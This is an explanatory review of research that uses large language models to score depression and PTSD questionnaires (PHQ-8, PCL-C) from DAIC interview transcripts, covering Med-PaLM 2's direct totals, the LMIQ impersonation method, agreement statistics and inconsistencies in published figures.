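# Scoring depression and PTSD questionnaires from interview transcripts with large language models

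## The questionnaires, the interviews and the measures of agreement

Doctors and researchers commonly measure depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with rating scales, which are short lists of symptoms. Each symptom gets a number for how often or how badly it troubles the person, and the numbers add up to a total. People fill in some of these scales themselves. For others, a trained interviewer questions the person and decides on the numbers. Since 2023, several research groups have instead given interview transcripts to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trained on huge quantities of text to produce text in reply) and asked it to complete the scale for the person interviewed. If this worked well, a conversation that was going to happen anyway could yield a score at very little cost.

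*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) uses a simple, typical prompt. It contains a sentence saying what the transcript is, the transcript, an instruction to rate the participant, the permitted answers, and one symptom from the questionnaire, called an item. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman how she has been sleeping, and she replies that since the spring she lies awake until three most nights and then drags herself to work. The item is "Trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much", and the answer describes the last two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" scores 1, "more than half the days" scores 2, and "nearly every day" scores 3. "Most nights" fits 2 best, though a 3 is defensible.

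The next item, on tiredness, is harder to score because she says she drags herself to work but not how often. The item after that is on appetite, and she has said nothing that bears on it. The model still has to produce a number for each item unless the instructions allow it to decline. Adding up the numbers gives an item sum. Some researchers skip the items and ask the model for the total in one answer, which is called a direct total.

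### Scales that people fill in themselves

Most of the depression studies use the Patient Health Questionnaire, which has a nine-item form (PHQ-9) and an eight-item form (PHQ-8). Mandal, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues (2025) list the eight shared items in *Enhancing Depression Detection via Question-wise Modality Fusion*: loss of interest or pleasure, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling bad about oneself, poor concentration, and moving or speaking unusually slowly or restlessly. The PHQ-9 adds thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Survey teams often leave that item out. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* gives as a reason that not all of the interviewers were trained mental health providers. Omitting the item changes totals very little in the general population, where few people report such thoughts.

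On both forms, a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. The evidence for that cut-off goes back to *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), in which a mental health professional telephoned 580 primary care patients within two days of their filling in the form, without knowing their answers. Of the 41 patients whom the professional diagnosed with major depression, 36 had scored 10 or more, a sensitivity of 88% (sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags). Of the other 539, 472 had scored below 10, a specificity of 88% (the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag). Even with these rates, only 36 of the 103 people who scored 10 or more had major depression, because so few of the patients were depressed. A positive screen is therefore a reason to ask further questions rather than a diagnosis.

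Later work has mostly upheld the cut-off of 10, though the best cut-off depends on the type of interview used for comparison. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) reports that across 100 studies and 44,503 people, a cut-off of 10 worked best against semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer may add questions and use judgement. Against fully scripted interviews, the best cut-off was 8. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* gives a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85% each for a cut-off of 10 against semi-structured interviews. Levis and colleagues also warn against choosing a cut-off from a small sample. In an earlier study of a postnatal depression scale, researchers repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from a pool of 13,255, and the best-looking cut-off ranged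 from 5 to 17. That warning applies to the interview collections below, which are not much larger than those samples.

For PTSD, the older studies use the civilian version of the PTSD Checklist (PCL-C), which has 17 items. People rate how much each problem has bothered them in the past month, and UNC's *PTSD Checklist* lists the answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Total scores therefore range from 17, for someone with no symptoms, to 85.

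Researchers disagree about the cut-off. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist for DSM-IV*, a reference page from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), traces the cut-off of 50 to work on combat-related PTSD and reports a sensitivity of 78 to 82% and a specificity of 83 to 86%. Among survivors of motor vehicle accidents, a cut-off of 44 did better, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. A study that uses 44 will count more people as having probable PTSD than a study that uses 50, even from the same answers.

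The PCL-5 replaced the PCL-C after the American Psychiatric Association revised its definition of PTSD in 2013. It has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 4. ISTSS's *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5* puts the cut-off at 31 to 33, though individual validation studies recommended cut-offs from 28 to 37. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *PTSD Checklist (PCL)* notes that scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

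### Scales that a trained rater scores

The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) covers ten symptoms. A rater interviews the patient and scores each symptom from 0 to 6, with written descriptions for the even scores. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues tested language models on recorded MADRS interviews. The paper lists "Apparent Sadness" and "Reported Sadness" as separate items. Apparent Sadness depends partly on what the rater sees, such as the patient's face and posture, which a transcript doesn't include.

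The equivalent for PTSD is the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS-5), which ISTSS calls the gold standard for diagnosis. *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults* explains that the 20 CAPS-5 items cover the same 20 symptoms as the PCL-5. A symptom counts as present if it scores 2 or more. A diagnosis requires at least one intrusive memory or similar symptom, one form of avoidance, two changes in thinking or mood, and two signs of being constantly on edge, plus significant distress or impairment.

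| Scale | Who scores it | Items | Score per item | Total | Common cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | the person | 8 | 0–3 | 0–24 | 10 |
| PHQ-9 | the person | 9 | 0–3 | 0–27 | 10 |
| PCL-C | the person | 17 | 1–5 | 17–85 | 44 or 50 |
| PCL-5 | the person | 20 | 0–4 | 0–80 | 31–33 |
| MADRS | trained rater | 10 | 0–6 | 0–60 | 20 (moderate depression) |
| CAPS-5 | trained rater | 20 | 0–4 | 0–80 | rule based on symptoms |

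An average error of 4 points is a sixth of the PHQ-8's range but only a twentieth of the PCL-5's.

### Measuring agreement

Studies of model scoring report half a dozen statistics, and a model can do very well on one and badly on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that five people have PHQ-8 totals of 3, 5, 7, 12 and 16. These totals are the criterion, meaning the scores a model is supposed to reproduce. Model A scores everyone 4 points too high, while Model B scores some people too high and others too low.

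| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Model A | 7 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Model B | 7 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 16 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the model's score and the criterion, ignoring direction. It is 4 points for Model A and 3.2 for Model B. The offset is the same average with direction included. It is +4 for Model A and 0 for Model B, whose positive and negative errors cancel out. Model B looks better on both measures.

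Correlation reverses the ranking of the two models. It measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Model A's correlation with the criterion is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between people, while Model B's is 0.73.

At the cut-off of 10, the two people with criterion scores of 12 and 16 screen positive. Model A flags both of them, but it also flags the person with 7, whom it scores at 11. Its sensitivity is 100%, and its specificity is 67% because two of the three people below the cut-off stay below it. Model B wrongly flags the same person and misses the person with 12, so its sensitivity is 50%.

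Cohen's kappa puts agreement on such yes-or-no decisions into one number, after allowing for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model A agrees with the criterion for 80% of people. The criterion flags 40% of them and Model A flags 60%. If both assigned flags at random at those rates, they would agree 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. Model B's kappa is 0.17.

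The remaining measure, the AUC (area under the curve), needs no cut-off on the model's scores. It is based on every possible pair of one person who is positive on the criterion and one who is negative, and is the share of pairs in which the model gives the positive person the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In this example there are six pairs, and Model A scores the positive person higher in all six (an AUC of 1), while Model B does so in five (an AUC of 0.83).

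So Model A ranks people perfectly but still sends one person too many for further assessment. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. Anyone who knows about the offset can correct Model A by subtracting 4 from every score, but subtracting a constant won't correct Model B. An offset doesn't change AUC or ordinary correlation, so some researchers prefer statistics that fall when one set of scores is higher than the other. Model A has an ordinary correlation of 1, but its concordance correlation, the statistic Mandal and colleagues use, is 0.74.

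MAE also has a weakness, because it can be low even when a program doesn't distinguish between people. A program that ignored the transcripts and gave everyone a 7 would have an MAE of 4 here, the same as Model A. In a group where most people score low, a program can get a low MAE by giving everyone a low score. Plain accuracy has the same problem. Where 70% of people are below the cut-off, calling everybody negative is right 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

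### How well people agree with each other

A model's agreement with a questionnaire or a clinician means little unless we know how well people do at the same task. Self-report and clinician scores for the same person differ, for understandable reasons. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer can ask extra questions and then judge whether a symptom is present (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*). Someone filling in a form alone has to rely on their own interpretation of "bothered" or "several days".

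The two kinds of scale also measure slightly different things. The PCL-5 records how much a symptom bothers the person, while a CAPS-5 rater combines how often it occurs with how intense it is. Someone who has one terrible nightmare a week might well mark "extremely" on the PCL-5 but get a lower score from the rater. People may also admit things on paper that they would not tell an interviewer, or the reverse.

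The closest match comes from the original PHQ-9 study. Patients' own totals correlated 0.84 with the totals a professional obtained by telephone, and the averages were almost identical (5.08 and 5.03). But the professional asked nine matching questions with the same four answer choices, so this is closer to filling in the form twice than to an independent clinical opinion. The figures for PTSD vary more. ISTSS reports a correlation of 0.92 between the older checklist and the older CAPS. *Lifetime and childhood traumatic experiences as risk factors for persistent post-concussive symptoms* reports that the main validation study found a correlation of 0.66 for the current versions.

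Even with correlations of this size, a questionnaire and an interview can often disagree about individuals. In *Screening for trauma‐related symptoms via a smartphone app*, 89 police officers completed the PCL-5 on their phones and also had a CAPS-5 interview. The total scores correlated at 0.77, but the two methods agreed on whether an officer had PTSD in only 75 to 78% of cases (kappa 0.49 to 0.53), depending on how the researchers scored the PCL-5.

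Two clinicians using the same structured interview do better. *A Multi-Method Approach to a Comprehensive Examination of the Psychiatric and Neurological* cites the CAPS-5 validation in male combat veterans, where kappa between raters was 0.78 to 1.00 and the intraclass correlation of their totals was 0.91. (The intraclass correlation resembles ordinary correlation, but several of its forms also fall when one rater scores consistently higher than the other.) When the researchers repeated the interview, the intraclass correlation was 0.78. Agreement may be somewhat lower in ordinary research practice. In the team's own project, agreement with an outside expert gave a kappa of 0.70 for current PTSD and 0.75 for lifetime PTSD. For the MADRS, Kebe and colleagues report only that raters had to reach a kappa of 0.80 on every item in training before they could score patients alone. Nobody measured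 their agreement afterwards, since a single rater scored each interview.

Without a shared structure, agreement can be much worse. Lin recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and made different diagnoses. Psychiatry responded to such findings by adopting explicit criteria and structured interviews.

By these figures, a model whose scores correlate with a self-report total at roughly 0.65 to 0.85 does about as well as a clinician with a purpose-built interview. The standard for agreement with a clinician's own ratings is higher, with an intraclass correlation near 0.9 and a kappa of at least 0.7. Models have one disadvantage in this comparison, because the figures come from interviews that covered every symptom on the scale, while most transcripts given to language models come from conversations that did not.

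### The DAIC interviews

Much of the research relies on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a collection from a single laboratory. Its best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, has 189 interviews of English-speaking adults. WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", a type of experiment in which a hidden person controls a system that appears automatic. Participants talked to Ellie, an animated woman on a screen, while an operator in another room controlled what she said and did. The extended collection, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software alone controlled Ellie, for a total of 275. People transcribed the DAIC-WOZ interviews by hand, but speech recognition software produced the transcripts of the 86 later ones, which contain only the participant's words.

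Ellie asks people where they come from, what they enjoy, how they get on with their family and how easily they sleep, and she follows up on some of the answers. She does not administer the PHQ-8. Sleep and mood come up often, but other symptoms may never be mentioned, and deciding what a model should do then is a separate problem.

Participants filled in the PHQ-8 themselves before the interview. In DAIC-WOZ, 57 of the 189 (30%) scored 10 or more, as did 29 of the 86 (34%) in the later interviews. Item scores are available for only some participants, and Mandal and colleagues note that the official E-DAIC test set has only total scores. Participants also completed the PCL-C, and Lin found that scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in DAIC-WOZ. With a correlation this high, a model that detected only general distress would look fairly good at scoring both depression and PTSD.

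All of these labels are self-reports, although several papers describe them as something else. *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2023) calls them "expert ratings" and concludes that its model's depression scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of "human clinical raters". Its methods section, however, correctly describes both questionnaires as self-report measures. Kebe and colleagues repeat the mistake when they summarise that result as alignment with clinician ratings.

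The difference affects how the results can be interpreted. If a participant's answers total 4 and a model gives 9, the model may have overestimated the symptoms, or the participant may have understated them on the form. A clinician's rating of the same interview would help to decide between these explanations, but Lin had none for either set of interviews. The wrong name can also lead to misleading comparisons. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared their model's kappa with published values of 0.35 to 0.76 for pairs of human raters, but their kappa measures agreement between a model and a form the participant filled in.

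## Asking for the total score: Med-PaLM 2

Research on this question largely begins in August 2023, when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried the simplest approach: they gave Med-PaLM 2 an interview transcript and asked for the total score. Med-PaLM 2 is a version of PaLM 2 that Google adapted to answer medical questions. Nobody had trained it to score psychiatric scales, and the prompt contained no scored examples, so the test was zero-shot.

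The transcripts came from the DAIC interviews. The team removed Ellie's speech, so the model received only the participants' words. Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues later did the same in *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* (2025), reasoning that an interviewer's questions can influence a model's predictions. A follow-up question, for example, can hint at how the person is doing. But an answer like "yeah" or "not really" means little without the question.

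The request contained two questions, first whether the model was familiar with the questionnaire and then what it estimated the participant's score to be. The request didn't include the questionnaire's items or permitted answers, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the scale in training. It also had to score the items and add them up in a single step. Someone who receives only a total of 12 can't tell which symptoms it includes, or whether the model guessed at the ones the participant never mentioned.

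Med-PaLM 2 gave reasons for its scores, and the team counted the clinical terms in them. The reasons for depression scores contained 118 depression terms and 8 PTSD terms, while those for PTSD scores contained 101 PTSD terms and 26 depression terms. So the explanations at least suited the questionnaire. But Galatzer-Levy cautions in a later conference talk, *The application of Large Language Models to Psychiatric Measurement*, that it is hard to know how a model's stated reasoning relates to its classification.

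The team also calculated a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output. A supplementary chart shows accuracy and the number of people left at each level of required confidence. A clinic could use such a score to keep only the answers with higher confidence, but it would have to assess everyone else another way.

The study covered 145 depression assessments and 115 PTSD assessments.

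| | PHQ-8 | PCL-C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| MAE (points) | 2.33 | 9.07 |
| RMSE (points) | 3.93 | 11.2 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are positive on the questionnaire, and F1 combines precision with sensitivity. RMSE (root mean squared error) is like MAE but gives large errors more weight.

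The PHQ-8 rates are consistent with 44 of the 145 people screening positive. If so, the model found 33 of the 44 and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 101. That is a respectable result for a single question with no examples. The correlation of 0.55 is less impressive, since self-report questionnaires and purpose-built interviews usually correlate at 0.65 or more.

### Why equal averages are not agreement

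The paper bases its claim that Med-PaLM 2's depression scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of human raters on a paired t-test. This test takes the difference between the two scores for each person and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. It found no reliable difference between the averages (t = 1.20, p = 0.23). They were about 0.4 points apart, as calculated from the t value and the RMSE.

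The t-test can't show that the model scored individuals correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Model B in the earlier example had an offset of zero but missed one of the two people who screened positive. A program that gave all 145 people the group's average score would pass the test. Small samples also make the test easier to pass, because real differences are harder to detect.

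Statisticians have warned about this mistake since the 1980s. Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, reviewed 210 studies that compared medical measurements and found that 38 of them had compared averages. They call the method inappropriate for measuring agreement. Most of the studies used limits of agreement instead, a range that should contain about 95% of the individual differences:

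limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The model's PHQ-8 scores and people's own scores have almost the same average, but the standard deviation of the differences is about 3.9 points, so the limits of agreement are nearly 8 points either side of the average difference. Someone whose own answers total 8 could get almost any score from 0 to 16 from the model, which ranges from no symptoms to moderately severe depression.

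The t-test also involved no clinicians, only the participants' own answers, and the research that the paper cites doesn't make up for their absence. One of the cited works, *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* (Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues, 2014), is a plan for a review and has no pooled results. The planned review was also about how well the questionnaire detects depression that an interviewer has diagnosed, not how well two people agree when they rate the same interview.

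### How a model can score too high and still miss most cases

Med-PaLM 2 seems to have overestimated PTSD symptoms by almost 9 points on average, yet it missed 70% of the people who screened positive. Its average PCL-C score was 36.5, against 27.8 for the participants' own answers. These results look contradictory at first because a model that scores people too high should flag too many of them, as Model A did, but Med-PaLM 2 flagged very few.

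Both things can happen if the model gives nearly everyone a score near the middle. Here is an invented example with a cut-off of 44:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 18 | 20 | 24 | 48 | 55 | 33.0 |
| Model | 34 | 35 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 37.6 |

The model scores the three people with few symptoms 12 to 16 points too high, and the two with many symptoms 7 and 13 points too low. Its scores are 4.6 points too high on average because more people have few symptoms than many. None of its scores reaches the cut-off of 44, so its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%. Subtracting the offset would correct Model A, but it would change none of this model's decisions. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would make every decision correct, since the model ranks all five people correctly.

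Scores on the real PCL-C are spread out in much the same way. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (Hassan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that 137 of the 275 people in the extended collection scored 17 to 29, 51 scored 30 to 44, and 87 scored 45 or above. An average of 36.5 falls in the band with the fewest people. A middling score is a fairly safe guess for a model that has little to go on, because it is never wrong by the full length of the scale. But it is a poor choice for screening, which depends on which side of the cut-off a person is on.

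### Published figures that conflict

How far this explains Med-PaLM 2's result is uncertain, because several of the published PTSD figures can't all be right.

The paper reports F1 values of 0.77 for the PHQ-8 and 0.64 for the PCL-C, but the usual formula, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), gives 0.70 and 0.45. Averaging the F1 for people who screen positive and the F1 for those who screen negative gives the published values to within about 0.01. This is a recognised version of the statistic, so the paper probably used it without labelling it. A reader who takes 0.64 for ordinary F1 will think the model was much better at finding PTSD than it was.

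The average and spread of the participants' PCL-C scores are harder to explain. The paper gives an average of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 11.5. Suppose that 45 of the 115 people scored at least 44:

- All 115 scores must add up to 115 × 27.8, or about 3,197.
- The 45 positive people account for at least 45 × 44 = 1,980 of that.
- This leaves at most 1,217 for the other 70 people, or 17.4 each, on a scale where the lowest possible score is 17.

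So all the positive people would have to score exactly 44, and nearly everyone else would have to report no symptoms. Even then the standard deviation would be 13, and any more realistic set of scores would make it larger. Other work on the same collection also points to a wider spread. In *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024) tested a program that guesses the average PCL-C score for everyone. Its typical error was about 15 points in one part of the collection and 20 in another.

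The average error doesn't fit either. If a model scores everyone too high, its MAE equals its offset. The offset is 8.7 and the MAE is 9.07, so the model's underscoring can total only about 21 points across all 115 people, or 27 allowing for rounding. But a sensitivity of 0.30 means that the model put about 31 people below the cut-off when they belonged above it. Each of their scores must be at least 1 point too low, and most would be much further off. Chen and colleagues report median PCL-C scores of 59.5 for people with both PTSD and depression and 49.5 for people with PTSD alone.

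The screening rates have smaller problems. With 45 people above the cut-off, finding 13 gives a sensitivity of 0.29 and finding 14 gives 0.31, so 0.30 isn't possible. With 70 people below the cut-off, one false alarm gives a specificity of 0.99 and two give 0.97. Rounding might account for this, or the team may have used different groups of people for different parts of the table.

The PHQ-8 column is more consistent, because a single set of counts reproduces all of its screening rates. Its error figures may still be too low. With a correlation of 0.55, the RMSE can't be smaller than about 0.84 times the standard deviation of the participants' scores. An RMSE of 3.93 is therefore possible only if the standard deviation is 4.7 or less, while the average-guessing test by Rosenman and colleagues suggests 5.7 to 6.5 for the collection. The 145 people may have had more similar scores than the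 rest of the collection. If they didn't, the true limits of agreement are wider than 8 points.

Galatzer-Levy, who works for Google, presents the table in the later talk without correcting it. The slides still describe the kappa as agreement with "Clinical Ratings".

The PHQ-8 screening rates are therefore usable as an early estimate of how well asking directly for the total works, but the PCL-C averages and error sizes are not. The claim that the model overestimated PTSD symptoms is also doubtful, because it depends on the average of 27.8, which seems too low. By Hassan and colleagues' counts, the average for the whole collection can't be below 28.3, and a group with 45 positive people out of 115 has a larger share of high scorers than the collection.

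### Why PTSD might be harder

The low PTSD sensitivity could still be real, possibly because PTSD takes so many forms. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Galatzer-Levy and Bryant, *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, whose title gives the number of symptom combinations that meet the diagnostic criteria. Two people with the same diagnosis may have few symptoms in common, so there is no typical way of talking for a model to recognise.

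Another part of the study partly supports this. The team gave Med-PaLM 2 written case studies, in which a clinician had already described the relevant symptoms, and asked for a diagnosis. The model named the right diagnosis in 71% of cases overall but in only 60% of the trauma and stress cases, the lowest rate of the five groups. However, there were only a handful of trauma and stress cases. The case studies came from a book published in 2013, which may have been in the model's training data.

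Variety can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found many more of the cases in the same interviews. They gave Llama 3.1 the diagnostic criteria and asked for a yes or no instead of a number. The model identified about 79% of the people with PTSD, though with many more false alarms. The participants' words evidently contained enough information to identify many of the cases, but Med-PaLM 2 may have had difficulty turning them into a number on an unfamiliar scale that starts at 17.

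The open issues Galatzer-Levy lists include the model's training data, the robustness of the results, and whether to improve the prompt or retrain the model. In the talk, he also proposes testing on real clinical notes and comparing different models.

Rosenman and colleagues asked another model, GPT-3.5, for the total in a similar way. On the collection's development set, its squared errors were larger than those from guessing the average for everyone, at 35.6 against 32.1 for the PHQ-8 and 252 against 235 for the PCL-C. On the separate test set, its errors were smaller than those from guessing the average, at 33.4 against 42.8 for the PHQ-8 and 336 against 407 for the PCL-C. Because the model beat the average guess in only one part of a small collection, the result is weak evidence that it can score individuals. The result doesn't rule out direct totals in general, since Lin later found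 that they ranked people as well as item sums did when models answered in digits. But when a direct total is wrong, it doesn't show which symptom the model misjudged.

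## Answering the questionnaire as the interviewee: LMIQ

Rosenman and colleagues got much better results from GPT-3.5 with LMIQ (Language Model for Impersonation-based Questionnaire Completion) than by asking it for the total. In LMIQ, the model answers one question at a time as though it were the participant. A second, much simpler program, trained on data from people whose totals are known, then converts the answers into PHQ-8 and PCL-C totals.

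### One participant's answers

For the woman in the first example, who sleeps badly and drags herself to work, LMIQ sends the model her transcript and one question, such as how much she is having trouble falling or staying asleep. The instructions tell the model to look for signs of depression, PTSD and other conditions, to note their absence, and to answer "as if you were the subject". The model replies with a number from 1 ("don't agree at all") to 5 ("very much agree"). LMIQ sends each of the 135 questions in a new session, along with the full transcript, so that the order of the questions can't affect the answers.

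Only 25 of the questions come from the PHQ-8 and PCL-C. GPT-4 wrote the rest in sets of five, and the team edited them by hand. Seventy are about mental health, from agoraphobia to substance abuse, 25 are about personality, and 15 are about family history, trauma and resilience. The team included them because psychiatric conditions share symptoms and often occur together, so an answer about panic might help predict a PTSD score.

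Her PHQ-8 answers might look like this (all the numbers are invented). The last column converts the model's answers to the PHQ-8's range by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 0.75.

| Symptom | Her own answer (0–3) | Model's answer (1–5) | Converted (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Low mood | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sleep | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Appetite | 2 | 1 | 0 |
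| Feeling bad about herself | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Concentration | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 20 | 9 |

The team tested simply adding up these answers to get a score, but the full method gives all 135 answers to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits. One tree might first check whether her answer on trouble sleeping is above 3, and then whether her answer on sadness is. If 12 of the people used to build the tree took the same path, and their PHQ-8 totals averaged 10, the tree predicts 10 for her. If two other trees predict 7 and 13, the average of the three is also 10. The real forests had 100 to 300 trees, each built from a slightly different sample of people. The PCL-C prediction works the same way.

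### How large the errors were

The team used the official split of the extended DAIC collection. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 163 interviews for training, 56 for development (choosing the settings) and 56 for the final test. The table shows the mean squared error on the test interviews and its square root, the RMSE, which is in scale points. The preprint and the published version give the same figures.

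| Method | PHQ-8 squared error | PHQ-8 points | PCL-C squared error | PCL-C points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average for everyone | 42.8 | 6.5 | 407 | 20.2 |
| Direct total, GPT-3.5 | 33.4 | 5.8 | 336 | 18.3 |
| Sum of impersonated answers, GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 4.9 | 196 | 14.0 |
| Full LMIQ, GPT-3.5 | 20.4 | 4.5 | 193 | 13.9 |
| Full LMIQ, Mixtral | 18.1 | 4.2 | 164 | 12.8 |

Asking about symptoms one by one produced most of the improvement over the direct total. For PTSD, this cut the squared error from 336 to 196, and the random forest reduced it by only 3 more. LMIQ's questions also show the model what the PCL-C covers.

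Impersonation may have contributed little. Rosenman and colleagues didn't test the same questions in the third person, so their results can't separate the effect of impersonation from the effect of asking about each symptom. In Lin's later test, telling a model to answer as the participant changed a median of 8% of screening decisions, compared with 35% for switching to a different model. The choice of model also mattered in Rosenman and colleagues' study, where Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, did better than GPT-3.5 on both scales.

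With 56 test interviews, one person can account for a difference between two methods. On the PCL-C, the forest's mean squared error was 2.6 lower than the error from adding up the answers. Reducing one participant's error from 14 points to 7 would produce that whole gain, even if everyone else's error stayed the same. On the PHQ-8, reducing a single error from 15 points to 4 would be enough. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

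The answers seem to contain information that the forest couldn't easily get elsewhere. A forest given an embedding of each transcript (a long list of numbers representing the text's meaning) had test errors of 38.2 for the PHQ-8 and 390 for the PCL-C, barely better than guessing the average. But embeddings contain far more numbers than LMIQ's 135, and 163 people may be too few for a forest to learn which ones matter.

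The paper also doesn't explain how the team turned the answers into PHQ-8 totals. Eight answers from 1 to 5 add up to at least 8, so nobody could score as free of symptoms. The team may have asked for answers from 0 to 3 in this test, since the full prompt has a blank for the answer range, or it may have converted the answers afterwards. The published PHQ-8 list has a ninth question, on how likely the person is to volunteer. It probably belongs in the agreeableness set, which is one question short.

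### Which questions mattered

To find out what each group of questions contributed, the team trained new forests without some of them. These are some of the test errors, again squared:

| Questions given to the forest | Number | PHQ-8 | PCL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | 20.4 | 193 |
| PHQ-8 and PCL-C only | 25 | 22.7 | 188 |
| PHQ-8, PCL-C and personality | 50 | 20.3 | 167 |
| All except PHQ-8 and PCL-C | 110 | 23.8 | 230 |
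| Mental health only | 70 | 25.4 | 196 |
| Personality only | 25 | 29.5 | 253 |

Rosenman and colleagues conclude that the original questionnaire items matter most for PTSD, while other questions can partly replace them for depression. The PTSD conclusion is well supported, because every set of questions that included the original items had a lower PCL-C error than every set without them, on both the development and the test interviews. For the PHQ-8, this was true only on the test interviews.

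Depression items are probably easier to replace because GPT-4 wrote near copies of them. Its major depression questions cover hopelessness, appetite, concentration, worthlessness and sleep, which correspond to five of the PHQ-8's eight symptoms. Its PTSD set has only five questions to replace the PCL-C's 17, and none mentions nightmares or avoiding reminders.

Smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The forest with all 135 questions predicted PTSD worse than the one with 50. Adding the 15 questions on family, trauma and resilience to the mental health set raised the PCL-C error from 196 to 229. With more questions, a forest is more likely to fit chance patterns among its 163 training participants.

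The team also ranked the questions by their importance to the forest's predictions. For the PHQ-8, two questions about sleep ranked far above the others, with 18% and 16% of the total importance. None of the top five questions for either scale was an original PHQ-8 or PCL-C item, which seems odd given how much the original items helped predict PTSD. This is likely because a forest splits importance among questions with similar answers, so an item with several near copies can look unimportant.

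One of the top five questions for the PHQ-8, "Do these experiences cause you distress or impair your functioning?", comes from the set on delusions. When the question is sent on its own, it is unclear which experiences are meant, and the model may have answered about distress in general. (The paper's diagram shows five answers per prompt, which would have supplied the context, but according to its text each question was sent separately.) Other questions, such as whether the person prefers a set schedule or being spontaneous, don't fit the answer scale. A forest can still use the answers if they differ between people in a consistent way, but they shouldn't be read as facts about the participant.

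### Right totals from wrong answers

The agreement scale causes a similar problem for the PHQ-8 items. The PHQ-8 asks how often a problem has bothered someone in the last two weeks, while LMIQ asks how strongly they agree that they have it, with no time period. Someone who sleeps terribly two nights a week should score 1 on the PHQ-8 ("several days"), but could strongly agree that they have trouble sleeping. Someone describing a bad winter that ended months ago could get a high score from the model but a 0 on the form. The problem is smaller for the PCL-C, because it asks about degree rather than frequency.

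Converting the numbers can't fix this. The PHQ-8's four answers are ordered but not evenly spaced, as Tang and colleagues point out, so multiplying degrees of agreement by a fixed number doesn't turn them into numbers of days. A trained second stage can learn what a 5 usually corresponds to, but it can't distinguish frequent mild trouble from rare severe trouble if both get the same answer.

The method's main weakness is that Rosenman and colleagues never compared the impersonated answers with the participants' real ones, which they say were unavailable. In the invented example, the model's answers add up to the right total, even though it overestimated her sleep problem by a point and missed an appetite problem that she never mentioned. The result would look perfect if only totals were checked, but a clinician who used the answers to decide what to ask about next would skip appetite.

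Some versions of the collection lack item scores, but later researchers had them. Tang and colleagues used PHQ-8 items for all 275 participants, and Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, used the items of both questionnaires. Unlike LMIQ, Lin's method scored speech with programs that measure how closely it matches or supports each item's wording. These scores tracked general distress better than specific symptoms. If LMIQ's answers behave the same way, they could predict totals well but reveal little about which symptoms a person has.

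### Lee and colleagues' linear version

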